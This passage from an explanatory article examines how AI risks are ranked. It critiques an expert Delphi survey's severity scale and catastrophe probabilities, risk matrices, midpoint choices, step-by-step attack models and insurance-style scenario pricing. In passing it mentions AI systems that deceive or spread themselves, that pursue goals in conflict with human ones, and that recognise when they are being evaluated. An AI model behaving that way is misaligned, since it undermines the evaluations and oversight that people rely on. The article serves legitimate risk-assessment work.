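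| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems able to deceive, design weapons, hack or spread themselves | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states that race one another and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to make or use weapons, including malicious software | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
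| Power centralisation | AI that concentrates power and wealth in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | AI systems that unintentionally spread errors | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The panel put the chance of catastrophe under business as usual at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, including some outside the top five. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure (regulation that doesn't keep up with AI). The chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones was about 17%.

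The experts expected mitigations to reduce every risk, lowering mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Even with mitigations, they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Those five were dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The researchers write that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

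The comparison depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The top level of this scale runs from a loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, to the end of humanity. An expert could give "catastrophic" a 10% chance while thinking only of a very expensive cyber attack. In forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, although the forecasters were different people. The researchers call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Even if the experts judged the chances well, which is uncertain, a minister who hears "10%" needs to know what kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

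### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The 18 estimates can't simply be added to get the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, because that chance depends on how much the catastrophes overlap. Adding 18 chances of 10%, for example, gives an impossible 180%. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that the less likely ones happened only as part of the most likely one, the combined chance would equal the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

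The researchers did not ask the panel for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring one because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan adds that the categories overlap and the underlying scenarios may interact.

Some of the top five categories overlap. If an AI system helps somebody make a biological weapon, the event belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" overlaps with other categories because it is a cause of the harms they cover. A race between developers does its damage through the unsafe systems they release, and an expert may count that damage again under whichever category describes it. The Centre for Future Generations removed such causes from its list of factors, but the Delphi list includes both causes and effects.

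How broad a category is also affects its rank. Suppose the researchers had split weapons and cyberattacks into three separate risks, and the experts had given each a 7% chance of catastrophe with no overlap. The total would still be 21%, but all three would fall below the 10% line and rank much lower. The researchers accept that broad categories hide differences within them, but they kept them broad because the panel already had to rate 24 risks under two assumptions, as well as the vulnerability of various groups and industries.

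Broad categories are a sensible way to survey a whole field in one questionnaire, but regulators cannot use the resulting ranking to rank individual scenarios. A category near the bottom can contain a scenario that deserves attention before any in the top category.

### The order depends on the statistic

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a mean severity of 3.49, but experts put their chances of catastrophe at 21.5%, 16.6% and 21.0%, respectively. Competitive dynamics can have the same mean with a lower chance of catastrophe because the experts who rated it put more points on severe harm or fewer on the mildest levels.

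False information moves even more between the two rankings. It is fifth by mean severity but no higher than eighth by chance of catastrophe, behind the other four of the five most severe risks, environmental harm, governance failure, and AI systems with conflicting goals. A government that funded work on the top five risks would include false information if it ranked them by mean severity, but not if it ranked them by chance of catastrophe.

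MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a set of interactive charts, lets readers choose between these orders by sorting the same data by mean severity or by the share of points on any one level. Another chart, explained in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, plots mean severity against the chance of harm at level 3 or above. It looks like a risk matrix but gives each risk an exact position, which avoids the problem of wide bands. However, both axes come from the same 100 points, and mean severity already reflects how likely the bad outcomes are, so multiplying the two would count likelihood twice.

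Many of the differences are also too small to support a firm order. The 95% intervals show roughly how far an average might move if the researchers had drawn a different group of experts. The interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) by almost five percentage points. Even the intervals for the highest and lowest chances in the top five overlap slightly. Overlap does not prove that two risks are equally likely, but a strict ranking from first to fifth is more precise than the data support.

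The raters also differed from risk to risk. The panel had 120 members with expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 with expertise in competitive dynamics. People who work on a risk may worry about it more than others do, so some of the difference between two risks' ratings may reflect who rated them.

The researchers asked all 272 experts a simpler question, which was to choose the three risks that concerned them most. This avoided the problem of separate groups of raters, and the order changed again:

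- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%
- power centralisation, 23.5%
- disinformation and influence campaigns, 22.1%
- loss of consensus reality, where personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts, 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6%

Competitive dynamics is not among these five, although it tied for first by mean severity. The largest difference the researchers report between the two rankings is for overreliance and unsafe use, where people trust AI too much or become dependent on it. This risk ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns and 20th by severity.

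The researchers suggest that experts may have picked risks that are prominent in public debate but outside their own field, or that they may care about harms the scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because its definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm measures either.

### How a five-point scale can reverse a ranking

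Averaging severity levels can rank two risks in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose Risk A is certain to cause a $1 billion loss, while Risk B has an 80% chance of causing a $50 million loss and a 20% chance of causing a $200 billion loss.

Risk A is certain to be at level 4, so its mean severity is 4.0. Risk B has an 80% chance of being at level 3 and a 20% chance of being at level 5, so its mean severity is (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 5) = 3.4. Its expected loss is (0.8 × $50 million) + (0.2 × $200 billion), or about $40 billion.

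| Measure | Risk A | Risk B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 4.0 | 3.4 | A |
| Chance of level 3 or above | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0% | 20% | B |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | About $40 billion | B |

On the five-point scale Risk A comes first, although the expected loss from Risk B is about 40 times as large.

This happens because the levels are equally spaced in the calculation but very unequally spaced in money. Each step from level 2 to level 4 multiplies the loss by about 100, and the step to level 5 can multiply it by more, but each step adds only one point to the score. When Risk B moves from level 3 to level 5, its score rises by two points and its loss becomes 4,000 times as large.

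For purely financial harm, each percentage point the panel puts on "catastrophic" adds at least $1 billion to the expected loss, since that level starts at $100 billion. A point on "severe" adds at most $100 million. A point on "catastrophic" therefore adds at least ten times as much to the expected loss, but it adds only a quarter more to the mean severity. A regulator who cares about expected financial loss would learn more from the chance of catastrophe than from the mean.

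Even the chance of catastrophe doesn't settle the order, because the top severity level has no upper limit. If the experts on false information had in mind a loss of $1 trillion, and the experts on dangerous capabilities a loss of $100 billion, the catastrophic part of the expected loss would be $128 billion for false information and $21.5 billion for dangerous capabilities. That would reverse the order. The panel didn't estimate how large each catastrophe would be, so nobody can calculate an expected-loss ranking from its answers.

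One argument for the five-point mean is that it lets people compare a death toll with a rigged election without putting a dollar value on either. Another is that it stops a tiny chance of an enormous loss from outweighing every other risk on the list. Some decision-makers will want that protection, but they should know that they are choosing it, because the scale discounts the largest harms implicitly.

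The boundaries between the levels cause further trouble. The researchers first set the bottom of the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They did not raise the top of the severe level to match, so, as they acknowledge, a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The question asked how likely each level of harm was over the next five years, but it could be read as asking about either annual or total losses. One panellist thought that reasonable measures would struggle to keep the cost of discriminatory AI decisions below $20 billion a year. A loss of $20 billion falls into the gap if counted annually, but totals $100 billion over five years, which is catastrophic.

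Two careful experts could agree on every detail of the dosing scenario and still disagree about its severity level. Suppose all 5,000 patients survive and treating them costs $10,000 each, or $50 million in total. The first expert rates the physical harm a 2 because nobody died, then raises the rating to 3 because of the treatment costs. The second counts the injured as casualties, decides that 5,000 of them are mass casualties, and rates the scenario a 4.

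The researchers accept that the severity levels may not match across different kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with 1 million deaths, might belong with more than 100 million. At the lower end, election interference shares a level with a loss of no more than $1 million, which many people would object to. Any scale that covers ten kinds of harm will contain some disputable matches, and each one moves some risks up the ranking and others down.

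### From the most dangerous risk to the first priority

A regulator with a limited budget also needs to know how much its spending would reduce each risk. The answers under the two policy assumptions give a rough idea. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from 17% to 12% for environmental harm. If the estimates are right and the two sets of measures cost the same, money spent on competitive dynamics would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about twice as much. Yet the widely reported list of five risks that stay above 10% includes environmental harm and not competitive dynamics. The list shows which risks remain large after mitigation, and these are not necessarily the ones that mitigation reduces most.

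ISO 31000's advice to divide effort in proportion to expected harm has the same weakness. Following it would mean spending the most money on the largest risk even if nobody knew how to reduce that risk.

The Delphi figures give only a rough indication of what action would achieve. The researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that more detail would steer the answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different measures. They give three possible reasons why the larger risks fell most. Those risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had further to fall. The researchers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The scale also leaves out urgency, which other schemes treat as a separate criterion.

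Priorities also depend on who ranks the risks. The panel rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The panel gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

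Information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable industries overall. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, for discrimination, and for overreliance and unsafe use. Overreliance and unsafe use covers people who trust AI in a medical emergency, and probably also clinics that let a dosing model run without a doctor. It ranked 20th of 24 categories by severity across the whole economy, so a health regulator that copied the general ranking would put one of the risks its hospitals are most exposed to near the bottom of its list.

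## What weak likelihood estimates do to a ranking

The health regulator ranked the dosing scenario above the faulty booking system, with 575 expected admissions against 360. That order depended on a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophic update. If the regulator's experts can say only that the yearly chance lies between 1% and 10%, the dosing scenario's expected harm over five years could be anywhere from about 150 admissions to about 1,355, or from less than half to nearly four times that of the booking system.

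Rankings of severe AI risks often depend on likelihoods at least as uncertain as this. The uncertainty has several causes, which distort a ranking in different ways.

### No record to count from

Insurers and flood engineers start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in the past. No AI catastrophe has happened, but the record is too short for that to be strong evidence that the risk is low. Companies have offered powerful chatbots to the public for about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be about a 66% chance of four years without one (0.9⁴). If it were 0.01% a year, four years without one would be almost certain. The record so far is only about one and a half times as probable under the low estimate as under the high one, although the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. The models also changed so much over those years that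 the record of the early ones is weak evidence about the next.

Cybercrime has a historical record, and the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* disagreed less about risks of that kind than about dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI systems with conflicting goals.

Even the cybercrime record has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts examined how to estimate risks from AI misuse and loss of control. Participants pointed out that databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI was involved, and that estimates of the damage from an attack vary widely between sources. They also expected it to become harder to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. That estimate requires knowing how often attacks succeed without AI, and there will be fewer such attacks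 to observe as criminals adopt AI for routine work.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Assessors can only estimate the probability of an event that somebody has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing AI with medicines. When regulators assess a new drug that might harm the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what it costs, and they need to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took over a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make this possible. Assessors of the most advanced AI cannot yet list the harms they are supposed to count.

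Carpenter and his co-authors blame some of this on what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Britain, for example, was late to add volcanic ash to its assessment.

Gaps in a list of scenarios lower the estimates for some risks more than others. Suppose assessors describe ten ways in which criminals could use AI for cyber attacks and two ways in which people could lose control of AI. If each of the 12 has a 1% likelihood and no two can happen together, cyber attacks total 10% and loss of control totals 2%. The difference may exist only because people know more about hacking. Jackson and colleagues write that many current estimates may be lower bounds because they cover only part of the danger. Coverage is partial even for cyber attacks, and much harder to judge for loss of control. A regulator who knows only that one risk is at least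 10% and another at least 2% cannot tell which is larger.

### One number, several stories

The Delphi study acknowledges that its experts may have imagined different causal paths to the same level of harm. If so, an average of their estimates can combine answers to different questions.

In the dosing example, suppose a pharmacologist thinks of a faulty update, a security engineer thinks of a criminal who tampers with the model, and both put the chance of a mass overdose at 10%. Their estimates match but cover different causes. If each is right about the cause they had in mind, and the two causes are independent, the chance of a mass overdose from one or the other is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Experts can also give different estimates without disagreeing. A software tester who considers only the update might say 1%, while a doctor who considers every possible cause says 15%.

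Written reasons help, but nobody can tell from the final average which story it describes. Jackson and colleagues add that few people know both a field such as biology and enough about AI development to judge how the two combine. An expert who knows only one of the two has to fill the gap with an assumption, and may never record it in the questionnaire.

### Spreading points over the categories on offer

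Panellists in the Delphi study divided 100 points among five severity levels. Someone with no idea what to expect might give each level 20 points, and someone with a weak opinion might start there and move a few points towards the levels that seem more likely. People tend to spread probability over whatever categories a question offers, so their answers depend partly on how it divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

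The panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations, and partition dependence could explain a good deal of that. A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of an equal split and the expert's real belief:

reported chance = w × 20% + (1 − w) × believed chance

Here w is the weight the expert unknowingly gives to the equal split. The table shows what experts would report for four different beliefs.

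| Believed chance of catastrophe | Reported if w = 10% | Reported if w = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 23.8% |

If experts gave the equal split a weight of 25%, those who believed that a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance would report about 5%. That belief would be within the range of the forecasting tournaments, although those used stricter definitions. Under the same model, the average weight for competitive dynamics cannot have been more than 35%, because the panel's estimate with mitigations was 7%, which is 35% of 20%. The effect also cannot have raised the estimate for dangerous capabilities to 21.5%, since an equal split pulls beliefs above 20% down. Partition dependence could therefore explain nearly all of the lowest estimates but none of the concern about dangerous capabilities.

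None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covered AI welfare, the risk that AI systems themselves suffer harm, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to rely on its low ratings, but their statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5% appears to include it. An estimate above 5% on a question that experts found hard to interpret makes it more plausible that the answer form contributed to the 5% floor.

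There are other possible explanations, and some may matter more. The published figures are means, so if 90 experts in 100 gave a catastrophe no chance and the other ten gave it 50%, the result would be 5%. The researchers report that disagreement about severity was widest at the extremes, which fits this pattern. They also mention that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They say the panel's estimates broadly agreed with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude, but that is a loose standard, since 0.5% is within an order of magnitude of 5%.

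A small experiment could separate partition dependence from other influences on the estimates. The researchers could give half of a new panel the same five levels and the other half six, with the catastrophic level split at, say, $1 trillion. If experts who saw no chance of catastrophe gave 25% weight to an even spread across the levels, their total for catastrophe would rise from 5% to about 8.3%, because two of the six levels would be catastrophic. If the total didn't change, the number of levels would not be affecting the answers.

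Partition dependence pulls probability estimates toward an equal split among the listed outcomes. If the pull were equally strong for every risk, the estimates would move closer together but keep their order. But people probably lean more on an equal split when they know less. Suppose experts believe an unfamiliar risk has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a familiar one has an 8% chance, while an equal split would put both at 20%. If the experts gave the equal split 50% of the weight for the unfamiliar risk and 10% for the familiar one, they would report 11% and 9.2%. The smaller risk would rank higher because the experts understood it less.

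### When the choice of midpoint decides the order

Careful assessors often give a range instead of a single likelihood. To rank scenarios, they need one number from each range, and how they choose it can reverse the order.

Suppose Scenario X has a likelihood between 0.01% and 1% and would kill 1,000,000 people, while Scenario Y has a likelihood between 5% and 10% and would kill 50,000.

| | Scenario X | Scenario Y | Ranks first |
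|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.01% to 1% | 5% to 10% | |
| Deaths if it occurs | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | |
| Range of expected deaths | 100 to 10,000 | 2,500 to 5,000 | Unclear |
| Expected deaths at the arithmetic midpoint | 5,050 (at 0.505%) | 3,750 (at 7.5%) | X |
| Expected deaths at the geometric midpoint | 1,000 (at 0.1%) | 3,536 (at 7.07%) | Y |

The arithmetic midpoint is halfway between the two ends of the range. The geometric midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. For X, the geometric midpoint is 0.1%, ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. The two midpoints are close for Y, whose range is narrow, but for X they differ by a factor of five, which is enough to change the ranking.

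The right midpoint depends on what the range means. The arithmetic midpoint suits a range in which every value is equally plausible. If that were true of a range from 0.01% to 1%, the likelihood of X would have a 91% chance of being above 0.1%. Experts who cannot tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 seldom mean that. They are closer to treating the parts of the range below and above 0.1% as equally plausible, so the geometric midpoint represents them better.

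But the range could come from two camps, one certain that the likelihood is 0.01% and the other certain that it is 1%. If each camp is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the average of the two, 0.505%, and X ranks first. The geometric midpoint, 0.1%, gives too little weight to the 50% chance that the likelihood is 1%, which is itself a serious danger.

Even for a single uncertain group, the geometric midpoint is too low for calculating expected deaths, because it is the middle of the group's belief, not the average. If each order of magnitude is equally plausible, the average likelihood is the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end. For X that is 0.99% ÷ ln 100, or about 0.215%, which gives 2,150 expected deaths. For Y it is 5% ÷ ln 2, or about 7.2%, which gives 3,607. Y still leads, but by much less than it does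 with the geometric midpoints.

The regulator may not need to settle the argument about midpoints. X would kill 20 times as many people as Y, so it ranks first whenever its likelihood is more than a twentieth of Y's. Wherever Y's likelihood falls in its range, X leads if its own likelihood is above 0.5%, and Y leads if X's is below 0.25%. More research on Y would be nearly useless for the ranking. If a year's work narrowed Y's likelihood to between 7% and 8%, X could still rank above or below it. Evidence that X's likelihood is clearly outside those two thresholds would decide the order.

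### What a risk matrix adds to the error

A committee could avoid choosing a midpoint by putting both scenarios on a risk matrix, but it would still have to choose a cell. X's range runs from 0.01% to 1%, which crosses the 0.2% line between the two lowest British likelihood bands.

The matrix would also introduce errors even if the committee knew the likelihoods exactly. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) sets out some modest conditions that a matrix should meet and works out their consequences. One condition, weak consistency, requires every point in a red cell (the top category) to represent a higher quantitative risk than every point in a green cell (the bottom category), according to Cox's definition as quoted in the management blog Eight to Late (2009). The condition does not cover the cells in between.

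Cox showed that under this condition a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. To see why, suppose a green cell covers likelihoods from 10% to 20%, the red cell next to it covers 20% to 30%, and both cover harms of 100 to 200 deaths. A scenario in the red cell with a likelihood of 21% and 110 deaths has an expected harm of about 23 deaths. A scenario in the green cell with a likelihood of 19% and 190 deaths has an expected harm of about 36 deaths. The green scenario is the larger risk, which breaks the condition.

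Along any edge shared by a red cell and a green cell, either likelihood or severity stays fixed while the other increases, so expected harm rises from one end to the other, whatever the numbers. There is therefore always a point just inside the red cell, near the low end, with less expected harm than a point just inside the green cell, near the high end. To prevent this, a matrix with red and green cells needs at least one more colour to keep them apart.

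Many published matrices fail tests of this kind. According to the magazine JPT, a review of petroleum engineering papers found that most authors had coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this mistake risk inversion and illustrates it with Cox's example of two fuel leaks.

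Cox also warned that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a regulator sets cutoffs of 50% for likelihood and 500 deaths for severity, and rates a scenario "medium" if it exceeds either cutoff and "low" if it exceeds neither.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 60% | 150 | Medium | 90 |
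| In between | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |
| Rare and severe | 15% | 600 | Medium | 90 |

Both scenarios the regulator rates "medium" are smaller risks than the one it rates "low". Scenarios X and Y have the same pattern, common among AI risks, in which the less likely scenario is the more severe one. More bands would reduce the error but would require finer likelihood estimates than assessors can give.

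Cox argues against using the cells to set priorities. A one-page chart with continuous scales and a bar for each range would show as much without the false boundaries.

### Reporting the strength of the knowledge

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven proposes that assessors report how much they know alongside each probability. A probability depends on background knowledge, he argues, and two people can both say 1% when one has a century of records and the other has a hunch. He would therefore have assessors rate the strength of their knowledge, usually as weak, moderate or strong. They ask four things:

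- whether their assumptions are reasonable or greatly simplify the problem
- whether they have enough reliable data
- whether the experts agree
- whether anyone understands the process that would cause the harm well enough to predict it

An ordinary infusion pump with ten years of fault records would be strong on all four criteria. The AI dosing service would be weak on data, because nobody offers it yet, and probably also on understanding of the model.

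Under this scheme the regulator might report "about 0.1%, weak knowledge" for X and "about 7%, moderate knowledge" for Y, rather than compare the two percentages as if they were equally well supported. Aven would give a low probability little weight if the knowledge behind it is weak, so X could not drop off the list just because its midpoint is small.

The scheme doesn't rank the risks, so a minister with two columns still has to decide whether a weakly supported 0.1% chance of a million deaths comes before a better supported 7% chance of 50,000. The ratings are also judgements, and assessors who want money for their own subject could rate the knowledge about it as weak to keep it on the list. Even so, most published AI risk rankings would be easier to interpret with a second column, because readers could see which positions are based on evidence and which could change after one good study.

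### Modelling the steps from capability to harm

Some researchers think assessors can do better than asking experts for one overall probability. SaferAI breaks a scenario into steps and estimates each one.

Jackson and colleagues describe how the method works for cyber attacks. Modellers select representative scenarios by type of attacker, target and technique. For each scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each attacks, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. They start with historical data on attacks without AI, then show experts the results of AI models on hacking tests and ask how much a model with those scores would change each estimate. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each estimate from the range the experts gave and calculates the damage, producing a range of yearly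 losses.

The effects of small improvements multiply in such a model. Suppose ten gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, an attack has five steps with a 50% chance of success at each, and a successful attack costs $4 million. About 3.1% of the 200 attempts succeed, and the yearly loss is $25 million. Now suppose AI brings in five more gangs, doubles the number of attacks per gang, and raises the chance of success at each step to 60%. The yearly loss rises to about $187 million, more than seven times as much. A regulator can also see that the extra attempts alone triple the loss, while the better odds at each step multiply it by about 2.5.

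These figures depend on past incidents, test scores, and experts' opinions about how the scores relate to real attacks. Jackson and colleagues consider all three weak. Several of them work at SaferAI, so part of the criticism comes from people who developed the method. Test scores measure hazard, not risk, so experts have to judge what a score implies about real attacks. The more a model relies on that judgement, the more its result resembles the overall guess it was meant to replace.

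To save time, SaferAI has also tried using AI models to simulate experts. In some studies, the simulated answers correlated well with human ones. Workshop participants were interested but divided, partly because human experts disagree, so there is no firm standard for checking the simulated answers. Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also circular, and Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to matter more as models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

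How to model steps that depend on one another is also an unsolved problem. Most current models assume that the estimates for each step are independent, so that an error in one implies nothing about errors in the others. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The resulting error can be large. Suppose experts think a new AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps, or weak, with a 30% chance at each. The average is 60% a step, so a modeller who treats the steps as independent gets 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, for the whole attack. But the AI model is either strong at every step or weak at every step, so the right figure is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is about 30%, almost four times higher.

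Correcting it requires more estimates. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Some researchers instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. But a yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and experts struggle to provide even a few reliable ones. Standard networks also cannot include loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Workshop participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile when the data are this poor.

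### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem and developed probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how individual failures could combine into an accident and estimates the probability of each combination. Its first large application was an American study of reactor safety in 1975. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an essay on applying the method to AI, reports that the study drew intense criticism and that the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for parts of it in 1979. The essay argues that the study was still worthwhile because its explicit assumptions let reviewers challenge particular data and modelling choices.

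Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why probabilistic risk assessment can't be applied to AI unchanged. The method combines the known failure rates of separate parts, such as the transformers and breakers in a power network, but an AI model has no such parts. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its behaviour can change when the developer retrains it.

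Assessors search for hazards by working through the AI system's features, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and tools, and tracing how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from kinds of harm to the features that could cause them. This should catch dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss. Assessors estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

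These bands show the uncertainty about X and Y better than either midpoint does. Y falls in the 1% to 10% band, which gives between 500 and 5,000 expected deaths. X spans two bands, from 0.01% to 1%, which gives between 100 and 10,000. Since the range for X contains the whole range for Y, the assessor should report that the evidence does not support ranking one above the other. That may frustrate a minister who asked for a ranking. Bands can also recreate the problem that Cox identified if somebody later treats them as scores.

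The numbers ultimately come from the assessors' judgement. The written reasons and reference examples make that judgement easier to check but do not replace it. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, and the problems they describe for the whole field apply to it. Assessors have no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete enough. They also cannot test a forecast of a catastrophe that has not happened, whereas a flood model can be checked against flood records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same lack of settled methods across AI risk management and attributes it to the pace of technical change.

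The workshop suggested testing parts of a risk model instead. Researchers can run a trial in which some novices use an AI model for a hacking task, then compare the improvement with the figure assumed in the risk model. They can also do a sensitivity analysis, changing one estimate at a time to see how much the result changes. If it barely changes, an error in that estimate matters less. These checks can expose a bad risk model, but passing them does not prove that its probabilities are right.

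### Asking insurers to price imagined events

Carpenter and his co-authors want to extend a practice from American terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The 2024 exercise included a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. It specified the time, the size of the explosion, the wind and the districts the dust would reach. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

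For AI, one team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls on the federal government to run this exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Carpenter and his co-authors account for outcomes that nobody has listed by dividing catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the last group into the middle one, where somebody can price them. In a simple version of their mathematics, the expected yearly loss from each group is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event.

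| Group | Events per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.1 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Imagined | 0.01 | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Not yet imagined | 0.005 | $200 billion | $1 billion |

An insurer that relied on past events would expect to lose $100 million a year. Adding the imagined scenarios would raise the estimate to $600 million, still less than half the true figure of $1.6 billion. Nobody involved could tell how much was missing, because the last row would not be on their list.

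The method can also lower an estimate. People may assign a high probability to a vague fear of disaster. Carpenter and his co-authors expect that writing out the steps will show how many things would have to go wrong. They want the writers and underwriters to work independently, so that the people who invent a frightening story do not also decide how likely it is.

The terrorism exercise is a better precedent for estimating severity than for estimating likelihood. The Atlanta question covers what an attack would cost if it occurred, not how likely it is, and property insurers have good data on buildings and wages. Underwriters asked to price an AI catastrophe would have no claims history and might rely on the same surveys and expert opinions that produced the weak estimates. In that case, a regulator would get a much better severity estimate for Scenario X, but its likelihood range would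 still be 0.01% to 1%.

Detail makes a scenario's probability hard to estimate. A bomb at one street corner at 11:00 on one Tuesday has a probability close to zero, so underwriters have to treat it as an example of a larger class, such as any radioactive attack on an American city. The probability then depends heavily on how wide they make the class. Detail may also make a scenario feel more likely, although each added condition can only lower its probability.

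The workshop did not settle who should write such scenarios or who should see them. Jackson and colleagues report a worry that a detailed scenario could help an attacker, and participants favoured sharing the general findings widely and the details only with trusted bodies. They also raised the concern that a company that describes a danger before anyone has a remedy could face legal action or damage to its reputation, and suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith.

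### Ranking with several models

The workshop's most practical suggestion for a regulator that needs a ranking more than exact figures was to use several imperfect models. Weather and climate scientists already combine models that make different assumptions. Two AI risk models might disagree by a factor of ten about yearly damage and still agree that one measure would prevent more harm than another. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy, and that disagreement is useful because it shows which assumptions most affect the result.

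The standard of evidence for an estimate depends on its use. A lower-bound or rough estimate may be enough to decide which measure to try first. But a regulator that sets a limit on acceptable risk needs a cautious upper estimate, because a model that covers only some scenarios will make a product look safer than it is. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, so for now a developer can choose a method that suits neither purpose.

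Agreement between models counts for less if they share their inputs. If three models use the same hacking tests and ten experts, they may rank the risks in the same order because they share a mistake. The regulator can check by asking for at least one model with different data and experts. For X and Y, it could then ask each team whether X's likelihood is above or below the range of 0.25% to 0.5%. If the teams disagree, the regulator should treat the two scenarios as tied.

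## How far ahead a scenario must be chosen

Two tied scenarios can still differ in how soon the regulator has to start work on them. A regulator is ready in time if

lead time ≥ action time

The last safe date for choosing a scenario is its arrival date minus the action time. For the dosing scenario, that was July 2026. The health regulator chose it in January 2027, so its rule will not take effect until July 2029.

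Forecasts of arrival dates are often poor. Action time is easier to estimate because governments publish the dates on which they propose, adopt and apply laws.

### The parts of action time

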